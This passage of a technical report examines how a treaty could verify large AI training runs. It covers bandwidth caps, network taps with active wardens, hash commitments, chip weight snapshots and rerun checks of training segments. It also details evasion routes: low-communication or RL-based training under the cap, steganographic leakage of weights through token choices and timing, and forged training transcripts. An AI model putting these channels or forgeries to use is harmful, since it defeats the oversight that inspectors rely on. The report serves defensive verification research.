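Lucid rounds this down to a slowdown of at least 350 times, with central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000. At 370 times, a run of 10^27 operations would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years. But the claim depends heavily on how pods are assigned to routers. If the Prover controls the assignment, it can put all the pods with the same slice behind the same router, which makes every delivery useful. Lucid estimates that the slowdown could then be as low as 25 times, and proposes that auditors control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly.

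The design also restricts honest customers. An AI agent that searches the web or runs code would have to do so from machines outside the pod and send each result back as a new request. Lucid considers the restrictions manageable for ordinary text services but disruptive for researchers who need to change software or access stored data directly.

### Training over the internet

The cap becomes less effective as training needs less communication, and several groups are working to reduce that communication for reasons unrelated to treaties. They want to pool chips in different places over ordinary internet connections. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces a method called SparseLoCo and reports its use in training a model with eight billion weights. Participants computed for about 4.5 minutes and then exchanged updates in 12 seconds on average,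 over a test connection that never exceeded 500 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, the same exchange could take up to 100 minutes.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Covenant-72B* to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and earned rewards for contributing computing power. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged updates every 30 steps. From every 4,096 changes to the weights, the software sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for an uncompressed update at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a decaying record of what it had left out and added this to later updates.

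The internet-trained model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.6 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, the internet-trained model scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ in data and training recipes. Earlier internet-trained models were smaller and scored lower on MMLU. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, scored 32.7 per cent, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2 per cent.

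The Covenant run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is a twentieth of the example treaty's limit. But if the run's compression worked as well for larger models, an update for the trillion-weight model would shrink from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. The table shows how long one pod would take to send it.

| Cap per pod | Full gradient, after every step | Compressed update, after every 30 steps |
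|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 7.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 2.5 days |

If a step takes ten seconds, 30 steps take five minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, a pod could send each compressed update while computing the next one and lose almost no time. At 1 megabit a second, training would still be about 700 times slower than normal. Lucid's cap therefore offers little protection against a model small enough to train within a pod (up to about 1.7 trillion weights, at 8 bytes per weight). The random router would not help much either, because every pod needs the same combined update.

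These figures somewhat overstate how easily the Prover could train over slow links. In the Covenant run, each participant downloaded the selected updates of all the others, so incoming traffic grows with the number of pods unless another machine combines the updates first. No published run has trained a trillion-weight model this way. On the other hand, the MIRI test tried infrequent exchanges without this kind of compression. With it, an update for the test's eight-billion-weight model would have been about 220 megabytes, and the servers could have sent several an hour without triggering either of the test's alarms, if they sent them slowly.

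Scher and Thiergart anticipated progress of this kind and expected the parties to tighten the cap in response. They doubted that training traffic would ever shrink to the size of text traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are less confident and list more efficient training among the ways the method could fail. The parties cannot tighten the cap below what honest customers need. By both recent estimates, a busy rack needs more than 1 megabyte a second for text alone.

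### Work that hardly uses the network

A Prover can also do prohibited work inside a single pod, where the cap has no effect. One pod of 128 H100s would need six years to reach 10^25 operations, but by Lucid's figures a rack of 72 newer chips, with a more compact number format, would need about 13 months. A site with ten thousand of those chips has nearly 140 racks, and each could train its own model. Lucid excludes single-pod runs from its claims and would leave them to a later phase in which inspectors rerun samples of the work.

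Reinforcement learning, which developers now use for much of the training after the initial run, is a harder case. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating rollouts takes most of the computation and is the same kind of work as answering customers. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a Prover that uses its declared chips, 95 per cent of the total, to produce rollouts and a hidden 5 per cent to compute the changes to the weights. A device that only counts bytes cannot distinguish the rollouts from ordinary answers.

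The Prover would still have to send new weights back to the declared chips. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 3-gigabyte section of a model takes about eight hours to arrive, whereas developers usually update the weights every few minutes. Clymer thinks reinforcement learning tolerates such delays well enough for the scheme to work. Scher and Thiergart raise a related problem with synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another. If generating it came to use most of the compute in training, most of the work would again be ordinary inference, which the cap would not slow.

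Clymer concludes that network limits alone would hardly slow training. He would want at least one further measure, such as proof that declared work accounts for over 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs accurately enough that almost no undeclared data could be hidden in them. He first called it an open question whether anyone could build these measures quickly, and later added that some probably could be. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also present network limits as one check to combine with others, and they leave tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

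## How can a cluster's traffic be recorded without revealing it?

To tell secret training from ordinary service, the Verifier needs to know the content of the traffic on a link as well as its volume. The Prover will not let the Verifier read the traffic, because it includes customers' private messages and sometimes model weights. The proposed solution is to record the traffic as commitments. A tap hashes everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and the Verifier receives only the hashes. Harack and colleagues call a boundary that does this a digital perimeter. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for such a boundary, which so far exists as a specification and a software simulation.

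### From the cable to the challenge

Suppose a customer asks a model in the data centre to summarise a contract. The working draft from MIRI follows a request of this kind through the whole system:

1. The request enters the cluster over a tapped link. The answer leaves over the same link, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and the operators' own commands.
2. The tap divides this stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It hashes each group without interpreting the contents.
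3. The hashes travel to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre. The Prover receives a copy and recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The Prover keeps the plain data and an index of which hashes belong to which request.
5. At any later time, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover puts the data behind them into an evaluation environment, a sealed set of computers that releases only an agreed result.
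6. Those computers hash the data again, check the Prover's index, and run the declared model on the customer's request to see whether it gives the same answer.

The Prover fails the challenge if it cannot supply the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the hash matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. Each successful challenge links one piece of traffic to declared work. After enough successes, the Verifier can use the sampling formula to calculate an upper limit on the share of traffic that came from undeclared work.

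The parties also have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with each token in its own packet. With one hash per packet, the Verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. A single hash for a month would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean rerunning the entire month's computation. With 100 packets per hash, the Verifier would store 2 petabytes a year, and each check would still involve only a little text.

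The Prover has to store much more. Services that show an answer word by word wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and the hash covers the formatting too. A year of such output comes to 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than one per cent of the price of the data centre. Most of this data is repetitive, so compression or a more compact format would reduce the cost considerably.

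Small groups also make it easier for the Verifier to guess the contents behind a hash. If a packet holds a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, in predictable formatting, the Verifier has only 200,000 candidates to try. A chip built for mining Bitcoin computes about 200 trillion hashes a second. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, such a chip could recover sequences of nearly seven tokens within a month, but ten tokens would take it about 160 million years. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or hashes that cover many packets at once.

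### The Secure Gateway Device

Customers' requests normally reach a data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts them before they go to the chips. Cankaya and colleagues place their Secure Gateway Device between this gateway and the internal network, where it can hash plain text. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data and the Prover stores the keys for later. A large site would need many of these devices, because every link between the chips and the outside world has to pass through one.

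Hashing the contents of messages is not enough, because packets can carry information in other ways. Each packet has headers, which contain the information needed to deliver it and reassemble the message, and the sender can choose some of their values freely. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a temporary port number from a range of about 28,000, and that choice could convey nearly 15 bits. The exact time a packet is sent can also convey information. A Verifier could record the headers and timing and still not know what they should have been.

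The device therefore contains an active warden, which rewrites passing traffic to destroy hidden messages. Cryptographers have discussed such wardens since the 1980s. This one sets unused padding to zero and replaces port numbers, starting sequence numbers and similar fields with random values. It stores the original values in a table, using about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right computer. A fixed rule for choosing the new values would be easier to check, but outsiders who could predict those values might hijack the connections.

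Whoever supplied the random values could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together by a coin-flip protocol. The Prover's device and the Verifier's device each pick a number and commit to it with a hash, so neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they agree. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was. The devices prepare these values in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so packets do not have to wait for a coin flip.

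The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing. Cankaya and colleagues assume delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds. A model takes about that long to produce one token, so few customers would notice the delay.

After this cleaning, a hash processor computes the commitments. It hashes only the contents of the packets, so the Prover does not have to store the headers. The hash processor belongs to the Verifier and receives all the traffic unencrypted, which the Prover would normally not accept. Optical splitters at several points solve this problem by giving each side a copy of what the other side's equipment receives and sends, without any way to interfere with it. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light continues down each. It contains no electronics, and according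 to MIRI an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

| Part | What a rigged version might do | How the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number devices, one from each side | Choose numbers that contain a message | Each has to commit before it sees the other's number |
| Active warden | Leave a header field unchanged | Both sides know the agreed random values and see the warden's output |
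| Verifier's hash processor | Send out secrets in place of hashes | The Prover sees the same stream and recomputes every hash |
| Prover's re-timer, which forwards the hashes | Alter or drop hashes | The hash processor sees what the re-timer sends on |

The hash processor could send correct hashes and still leak information through their timing or through small variations in the light. To prevent this, the Prover's re-timer converts the hashes into electrical signals and retransmits them. The tap does not attach its own timestamps, because their last digits could also hide a message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive.

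With this arrangement, neither side has to trust a chip that the other side supplied. This avoids a problem that arms-control researchers worked on for three decades with little success. A manufacturer can rig a chip without adding any components, by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking how a chip was designed and made. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Any chip in the gateway may still be rigged, but the design is meant to ensure that the other side would see the consequences.

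The Prover might detect a leak too late to stop it. If the Verifier's hash processor sent a secret key in place of a hash, the Prover would discover this when it recomputed the hash, but the key might already have left. The protection works against a covert adversary, meaning one that won't cheat if it expects to be caught. A rigged device could also make occasional errors on purpose, and each error could convey one bit. MIRI suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many errors they will tolerate. It does not settle how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

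### What could still leak

The warden can remove hidden data from the parts of a message that surround its content, but it cannot rewrite the answer to a customer's question. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a dishonest Prover could hide data in those choices. If the Verifier knows the random seed, rerunning the model should produce the same choices, but the check has to tolerate some deviations because of small numerical differences between machines. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance lets a Prover hide about 0.1 bits per token.

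If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster produces 400 million tokens a second, and the hidden channel could carry 40 million bits a second, or 0.1 bits per token. The Prover could then leak a 1-terabyte model (500 billion weights at two bytes each) in about 2.3 days. Without reruns, the Prover could choose tokens freely, sending about 17 bits in each, and leak the same model in 20 minutes.

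The estimate is a worst case, which assumes that every chip is serving text at full speed and that the Prover controls all of the answers. On the same assumptions, a cluster of ten thousand chips, as in the example treaty, would leak 2 million bits a second and take about 46 days to send the model. The figure of 0.1 bits is itself uncertain. It comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model with 30 billion weights and set the tolerance so that honest output would raise a false alarm once in 10,000 cases. A stricter check would leave less room for hidden data but raise more false alarms.

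Cankaya and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to make reruns exact, so the check needs no tolerance. The Prover would record its hardware, software versions, random seeds and how it grouped requests, and the Verifier would repeat the calculation on identical hardware or imitate that hardware in software. The second is to have the warden make the final choice of each token. The cluster would send its 50 or so most likely tokens with their scores, and the warden would add just enough noise to mask the differences between machines before choosing one. The extra trip would take microseconds, but Cankaya and colleagues claim only that this remedy should work in principle.

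*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya, estimates how much leakage would matter for a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 100 million tokens a second. To smuggle out a thousandth of that output, a Prover would need 1.6 to 3.2 million bits a second. A cluster half the size of the one in the worst case could leak 20 million bits a second, at least six times as much. Cankaya guesses that strict rules could bring the leakage down to about 100 bits a second, but describes the note's estimates as "informed guesses at best". A rate that low is possible only if reruns leave the Prover almost no freedom in its outputs. Cankaya also led the work on the gateway and wrote the working draft from MIRI, so these three sources are not independent.

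The other channels are easier to close. With a 10-millisecond buffer on a 100-gigabit link, the number of packets in each interval could convey 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could convey much more, because the Prover controls all of those connections. Under the proposed remedy, the warden would fix the number of packets per connection and their order, so that only the opening and closing of connections would carry information.

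A Prover could also leak data by cutting some answers short and blaming faulty hardware. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, about one per 50,000 chip-hours, 200,000 chips would fail 96 times a day. If answers run to at most 8,000 tokens, the point where an answer stops can convey 13 bits. That makes roughly 1,000 bits a day, so sending the 1-terabyte model would take about 20 million years. A Prover could fake more failures than this, but the Verifier could check the recorded traffic for an unusual failure rate, and the warden could add random failures of its own to obscure the signal. This estimate uses a failure rate from training because Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable figures for chips that serve customers.

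A rerun cannot confirm some outgoing data, such as chip temperatures or fan speeds. The gateway hashes these readings but cannot verify them, so the parties would need a rule limiting how many leave the building.

None of these measures restricts what data enters the cluster. Customers' prompts can contain anything, and a Prover could hide instructions for secret work in them. Large results would be hard to get out, but a small one might not be. A month of secret computation could produce a single design or a yes-or-no answer that fits into a few thousand bits. Cankaya and colleagues do not settle which harmful projects would have such small results, and would rely on other evidence of what the chips were doing to catch them.

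### Taps between the chips

Some of that evidence could come from other networks further inside the data centre, which connect the chips to storage and to one another. Cankaya estimates the traffic for a group of 256 H100s and the cost of tapping it.

| Where the tap is | What it sees | Traffic per 256 chips | What it could record | Cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers, commands and files | Under 1 gigabit a second for text | Everything | Under 0.01% |
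| Storage network | Training data, models loaded, checkpoints saved | About 1.5 terabits a second on average | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between chips | Gradients and intermediate results | Up to 205 terabits a second | A random sample | 0.2–1.5% |

Recording traffic at the edge is cheap because text is compact. For a site with 200,000 chips that cost $9.3 billion, Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost $885,000, even allowing for a hundred times more traffic than the estimate for text. These figures exclude guards and the other physical measures that stop a Prover from bypassing the taps.

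A tap at the perimeter works well when the chips are serving customers. A few hundred chips can hold a whole model, so the parties could draw a perimeter around each such group, and every answer that leaves it should follow from a request that entered. The same tap is less useful for training, because groups exchange gradients at every step and a perimeter around a single group would cut through some of the busiest links in the building. A perimeter around the entire cluster would avoid those links, but a training run might take in its data once, compute for a month and send out one model, and the tap would record nothing about the steps in between. To follow a run while it is in progress, the Verifier needs taps on the storage network, which would record each checkpoint, or on the links between groups.

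The traffic between chips is too large to store in full, because 256 chips at full speed exchange about 26 terabytes a second. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link between groups and connecting the splitters to an optical switch, which passes traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The Prover would not know which link the recorder was reading. The recorder would keep about 0.01 per cent of the traffic, and the equipment would cost about $25,000 for each group of 256 chips, which is worth about $12 million.

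Even with this small sample, a month of secret training would leave about four minutes' worth of recorded traffic at every group of chips that took part. A gradient depends on the model's current weights and all the data in the batch, so two different runs are very unlikely to produce the same one. The Prover would label each transfer with the job, training step and part of the model it belongs to. The Verifier could then rerun that step from a declared checkpoint and compare the result with the recorded gradient. A single recorded gradient that matches no declared run would be grounds for an investigation. Establishing from such samples that the cluster ran only the declared program is much harder and remains an unsolved problem.

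Confidentiality is also harder to protect between chips than at the edge. At the edge, the Prover can store all the traffic, so the tap needs to keep only hashes. Between chips, the Prover would have to regenerate the recorded numbers bit for bit for the hashes to match. If it can't, the recorder has to store the numbers themselves, and would then hold the Prover's secrets.

Splitters are also easier to add to some links than to others. A splitter diverts 5 to 10 per cent of the light, and many short links inside existing clusters use an older type of fibre with too little light to spare. Cankaya estimates that replacing the parts at both ends of these links would cost about one per cent of the data centre's price. Even on suitable fibre, some connections in a large cluster are already close to failing, and adding splitters would make a few of them fail.

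Copper cables cannot be split passively. A tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and regenerate it, which requires the manufacturer's help and, by Cankaya's estimate, at least a year before production could start. Nvidia's racks of 72 chips use copper internally, so passive taps cannot record traffic that stays within a rack. Tapping the connection between a processor and its memory would mean redesigning parts that the manufacturer packages together.

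This blind spot is growing because manufacturers are connecting more chips in ways that taps cannot easily reach. Google already links over 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod, using optical connections that tolerate splitters poorly. If the taps sat only between pods, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap. Cankaya therefore expects that verification will have to rely more on taps at the edge and on the storage network.

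Encryption may also make recorded traffic harder to check. Most large clusters do not currently encrypt the traffic between their chips, but Nvidia is building encryption into its newer products. In the strictest versions, the keys stay inside the chips and even the operator cannot read them. A tap would then record data that nobody could decrypt for a later check, unless the parties agreed to switch off this kind of encryption on the tapped links.

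### What exists so far

Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of the gateway handled about 39 million bits a second. A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips would send out about 640 billion bits a second, roughly 16,000 times as much. This gap is weak evidence against the design, because they wrote the simulation in Python, which is slow for this purpose, and the real device would use dedicated hardware. They point out that Google has processed 37 billion bits of network traffic a second in software on one ordinary server.

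Several components already work in other settings. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, an active warden that runs on a programmable network switch and cleans headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, because regulators require a complete record and some traders try to hide what they do. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit link using around an eighth of its circuits. But the owners of these systems trust the equipment, while the gateway would have to work for two states that each suspect the other of having rigged it.

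MIRI's working draft, which cites work from June 2026, reports that nobody had yet built an active warden into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip. A treaty would probably need one, because a design without software gives an attacker less to exploit. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of the whole gateway in a few months, with one server standing in for the data centre and another for the evaluation environment. The engineering firm Amodo is investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of current AI networks.

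The most basic missing information is what traffic flows in and out of a large AI data centre. Operators know this, but Cankaya had no access to their data. The estimates for edge taps start from the text that customers receive and add a generous margin for everything else, such as backups, software updates and engineers' remote sessions. If that other traffic turns out to be large or hard to reproduce in a rerun, the taps will cost more and the Prover will have more places to hide a message.

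## How does rerunning a declared training run confirm it?

Hashes from a network tap, or a gradient recorded between two chips, are useful evidence only if the Verifier can compare them with a record of the run they supposedly came from. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a comparison could work for large training runs. In this design, AI chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the Prover keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all chips, read their logs, and check that each snapshot fits a transcript. Nobody has built the whole system, and researchers have tested the transcript checks only on small models.

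### Snapshots from the chips

During a large run, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights, which changes at every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) stops the chip at random moments, copies the slice to the Prover's storage, and computes a hash of it. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that no other program can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each copy.

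When an inspector later finds the hash, the Prover has to provide the matching slice and explain how it came about. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so two unrelated runs will practically never produce the same one.

Shavit assumes that each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip that spends 30 days on a run has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e^−3) of logging at least one snapshot from it. Suppose a secret run occupies 3,800 of a Prover's 100,000 H100s for those 30 days, which is enough for about 10^25 operations at the chips' theoretical top speed. Each chip the inspectors pick then has a 3.6 per cent chance of containing evidence of the run. If they examine 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run.

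The Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors also get more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Smaller runs are much harder to find. For a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 of the same Prover's chips a year. Shavit also considers a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding runs of 10^25 operations in that stock would take 232,000 inspections a year. This would require 232 inspectors examining 1,000 chips each, compared with the IAEA's total of about 280 inspectors in 2021.

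These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run would show a model still within the limit.

The firmware would have to find the weights among everything else in the chip's memory and distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to make that distinction and would exempt some chips until somebody finds one. Many existing chips also lack the security features that the logging needs. Recording gradients on randomly chosen links could serve the same purpose without changing the chips.

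### What a transcript contains

Shavit writes a training transcript as a set of three parts:

*T* = {*M*, *D*, *W*}

*M* is everything except the data needed to repeat the run, including the code, the random seed and settings such as how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. *D* is the training data, divided into batches in the order the chips processed them. *W* is the series of checkpoints.

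A good checking procedure almost always accepts a true transcript and almost always rejects a forged one. Shavit rates a procedure by two amounts of computation. *J* is the most the Verifier needs for a check, and *F* is the least a forger would need to have more than a small chance of passing. *J* should be a small fraction of the training run's computation. *F* should be several times the run's computation, because a state might willingly do a training run twice to hide a violation. No practical procedure has a proven value of *F*. Existing procedures rely on tests that have worked against the forgeries tried so far.

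Combined with the commitments described earlier, the procedure has six steps:

1. Before training starts, the Prover commits to its code, settings, seed and data, including the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends the Verifier a hash of each.
3. The Verifier chooses some segments, which are the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. It picks most of them at random and adds any that look suspicious.
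4. At a secure site, the Prover supplies the code, the data and the two checkpoints for each chosen segment. Computers there confirm that these match the hashes.
5. The computers load the first checkpoint and repeat the training steps.
6. They compare the weights they arrive at with the second checkpoint.

For the last step, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

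error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*₂‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖)

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two saved checkpoints, *Ŵ* is the result of the rerun, and the double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved 10 units between the checkpoints and the rerun ends 0.1 units from *W*₂, the error is about 1 per cent. The Verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance, which must allow for small numerical differences between machines.

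These differences add up over a run, which is one reason to check short segments instead of repeating all of it. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so earlier differences do not carry over.

### Rerunning 300 segments out of 10,000

Suppose the Prover in the example treaty declares a model with one trillion weights, trained for 100,000 steps in a month on its ten thousand chips. The Prover saved a checkpoint every ten steps, which divides the run into 10,000 segments of about four minutes each. Rerunning 300 of them requires 3 per cent of the original computation. At the same efficiency, that would take 300 chips a month, or all ten thousand chips just under a day. The segments can run in any order, or at the same time.

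By the sampling formula, rerunning 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95 per cent chance of including a false one if the Prover falsified 1 per cent of all segments, but only a 3 per cent chance if it falsified one segment.

At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, so the whole series needs 20 petabytes for the weights alone. If the optimiser is Adam, which is widely used, its state adds two four-byte numbers per weight and brings the total to 100 petabytes. At the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for their gateway, this storage would cost about €1.8 million, less than one per cent of the price of the chips.

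Since the number of reruns does not depend on the number of segments, shorter segments make the reruns cheaper but take more storage.

| Number of segments | Training steps in each | Cost of 300 reruns, as a share of the run | Storage for weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 2 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3% | 20 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 200 petabytes |

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to avoid part of this trade-off. The Prover would save few checkpoints during training. If the Verifier selected a long segment, the Prover would rerun it on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often, and the Verifier would then select from the shorter segments. They could repeat this until the segments were short enough for the Verifier to rerun. This would also reduce the amount of specialised hardware the Verifier has to own. Nobody has tested the method, and the Prover would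 have to repeat its work accurately enough to arrive at the checkpoint it originally committed to.

To find a single false segment, such as the splice described earlier, the Verifier needs a test that uses little enough compute to run on every segment and shows which ones to rerun.

### Proof-of-learning

Checking a training run by its checkpoints began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that developers could prove they had trained a model if someone stole the final weights and claimed them. A thief who has only the final weights does not know the random choices made during training, and would have to invent a history that ends in those weights. The same method could show that hired computers had done the training a customer paid for.

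In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer records checkpoints, the training settings, the data used between checkpoints, and hashes of that data. The verifier first uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights are consistent with random draws from the distribution the developer claims to have used. It then reruns the segments in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training changes the weights in small steps, while a forger who takes shortcuts has to make larger changes somewhere.

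Jia and colleagues tried this on two image-recognition networks, each trained for 200 passes through a set of 50,000 small pictures. The test for random starting weights detected training in one network after an average of seven steps and in the other after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing. They concluded that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

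Later researchers overturned that conclusion by producing false proofs with little compute, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions. The failures showed that a protocol needs three things beyond the original scheme. The Prover must not be able to choose its starting weights, even if they look random. It must commit to its data before it knows what effect each batch will have. And the verifier must examine every segment in some way, because a forger who knows that only the largest jumps are checked can avoid making conspicuous ones.

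A treaty Verifier also faces a stronger opponent than a model's owner does in an ownership dispute. A thief who claims to have trained the model wants to save the cost of training and lacks the true record. The Prover in a treaty has already done the training, knows exactly what happened, and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit therefore treats proof of a complete training transcript as a harder problem than proof-of-learning. However, the Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so the Prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing what they check, much as states do not know all the IAEA's methods.

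### Fixing the start and the order of the data

Choi and colleagues call their version proof-of-training-data. It has to show which data produced a given set of weights, and they split this into two requirements. The declared checkpoints must have come from the declared training, and the Prover must be unable to find a second, innocent dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. A rerun tests only the first requirement, because if a false dataset did lead to the declared weights, every segment would pass.

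To meet the second requirement, they take away the Prover's choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a random seed *s*, which the Prover has to calculate from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₙ*), *r*)

H is a hash function, and *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the items of training data. The Prover can choose the 32-bit number *r*, which lets it repeat an experiment with different seeds. Publicly known random generators turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order are a validation set, held out of training to test the model on text it has not seen.

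If the Prover changes even one bit of one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. To write a batch of text that pushes the weights in a convenient direction at step 50,000, a forger would need to know the weights at that step. But it has to fix the text before training starts, and any later change to the text would produce a different run.

A forger could instead try many seeds to find starting weights that lead to the desired model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impossible number of attempts. Rearranging the units in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. Each arrangement is a different set of weights, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so the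 chance of ending near one particular set is tiny. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which is false for some very simple networks and which nobody has proved for large ones.

### Has the model memorised what it just read?

The cheap test that Choi and colleagues run on every segment relies on a side effect of training. Language models predict text slightly better if they have recently trained on it. The researchers measure the effect for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

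memorisation = average loss on the validation set − loss on *d*

If the Prover trained on a segment's data, the model's memorisation of that data should rise sharply between the checkpoints before and after the segment. An invented checkpoint should not show this rise.

They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used three public models from the Pythia series, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The developer of Pythia had published the exact order of the training data. Memorisation of each segment of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then faded. When the researchers compared the GPT-2 checkpoints with a different random order of the same data, the pattern disappeared.

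The test needs little data. The Verifier could take 100 passages from a segment and count how many show a larger rise than the median passage in the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, the count would be about 50, and it would reach 65 or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A count that high would therefore be good evidence that the declared order is true. In the experiments, 1 per cent of the data was enough to show the pattern, and sometimes 0.1 per cent was enough.

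A similar calculation limits how much of the declared data the Prover could have skipped. The Verifier measures how much memorisation of each validation passage rose, and finds the level below which the lowest tenth fall. Skipped passages should behave like validation passages, so about a tenth of them should also fall below that level. If only 0.5 per cent of the segment's passages do, the Prover skipped at most about 5 per cent of the segment. A higher result does not prove that the Prover skipped anything, but is a reason to rerun the segment.

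Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of forgery on GPT-2:

| What the Prover does | What the Verifier can see |
|---|---|
| Joins the first part of one run to the last part of another | The weights change abruptly, and the later checkpoints have no memory of the earlier data |
| Hides the join with a series of blended checkpoints | The average loss looks smooth, but the blended checkpoints have not memorised their data |
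| Trains on extra data that it does not declare | The memorisation test shows nothing, but the weights move unusually far and a rerun does not match |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too few passages show a rise in memorisation |

They added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code from GitHub to one segment, and reruns revealed both. On the smallest Pythia model, a rerun also revealed an addition of about 3 per cent. The test distinguished honest segments from those where the Prover had skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data, but it did not give a useful limit for the smallest Pythia model.

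A Prover could try to combine two of these forgeries by adding secret data to a segment and skipping an equal amount of declared data. The weights may then move by a normal distance, and the test for skipped data is most likely to expose the forgery. The full protocol therefore applies several tests to every segment and reruns any segment that fails a test. It also reruns some segments at random, because a Prover that added data to every segment would leave no outliers.

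The loss calculations for every segment take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. They use four samples, each 1 per cent of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step. Adding 300 random reruns would bring the Verifier's total in the example to about 4.3 per cent of the run's computation, plus whatever it needs for suspicious segments.

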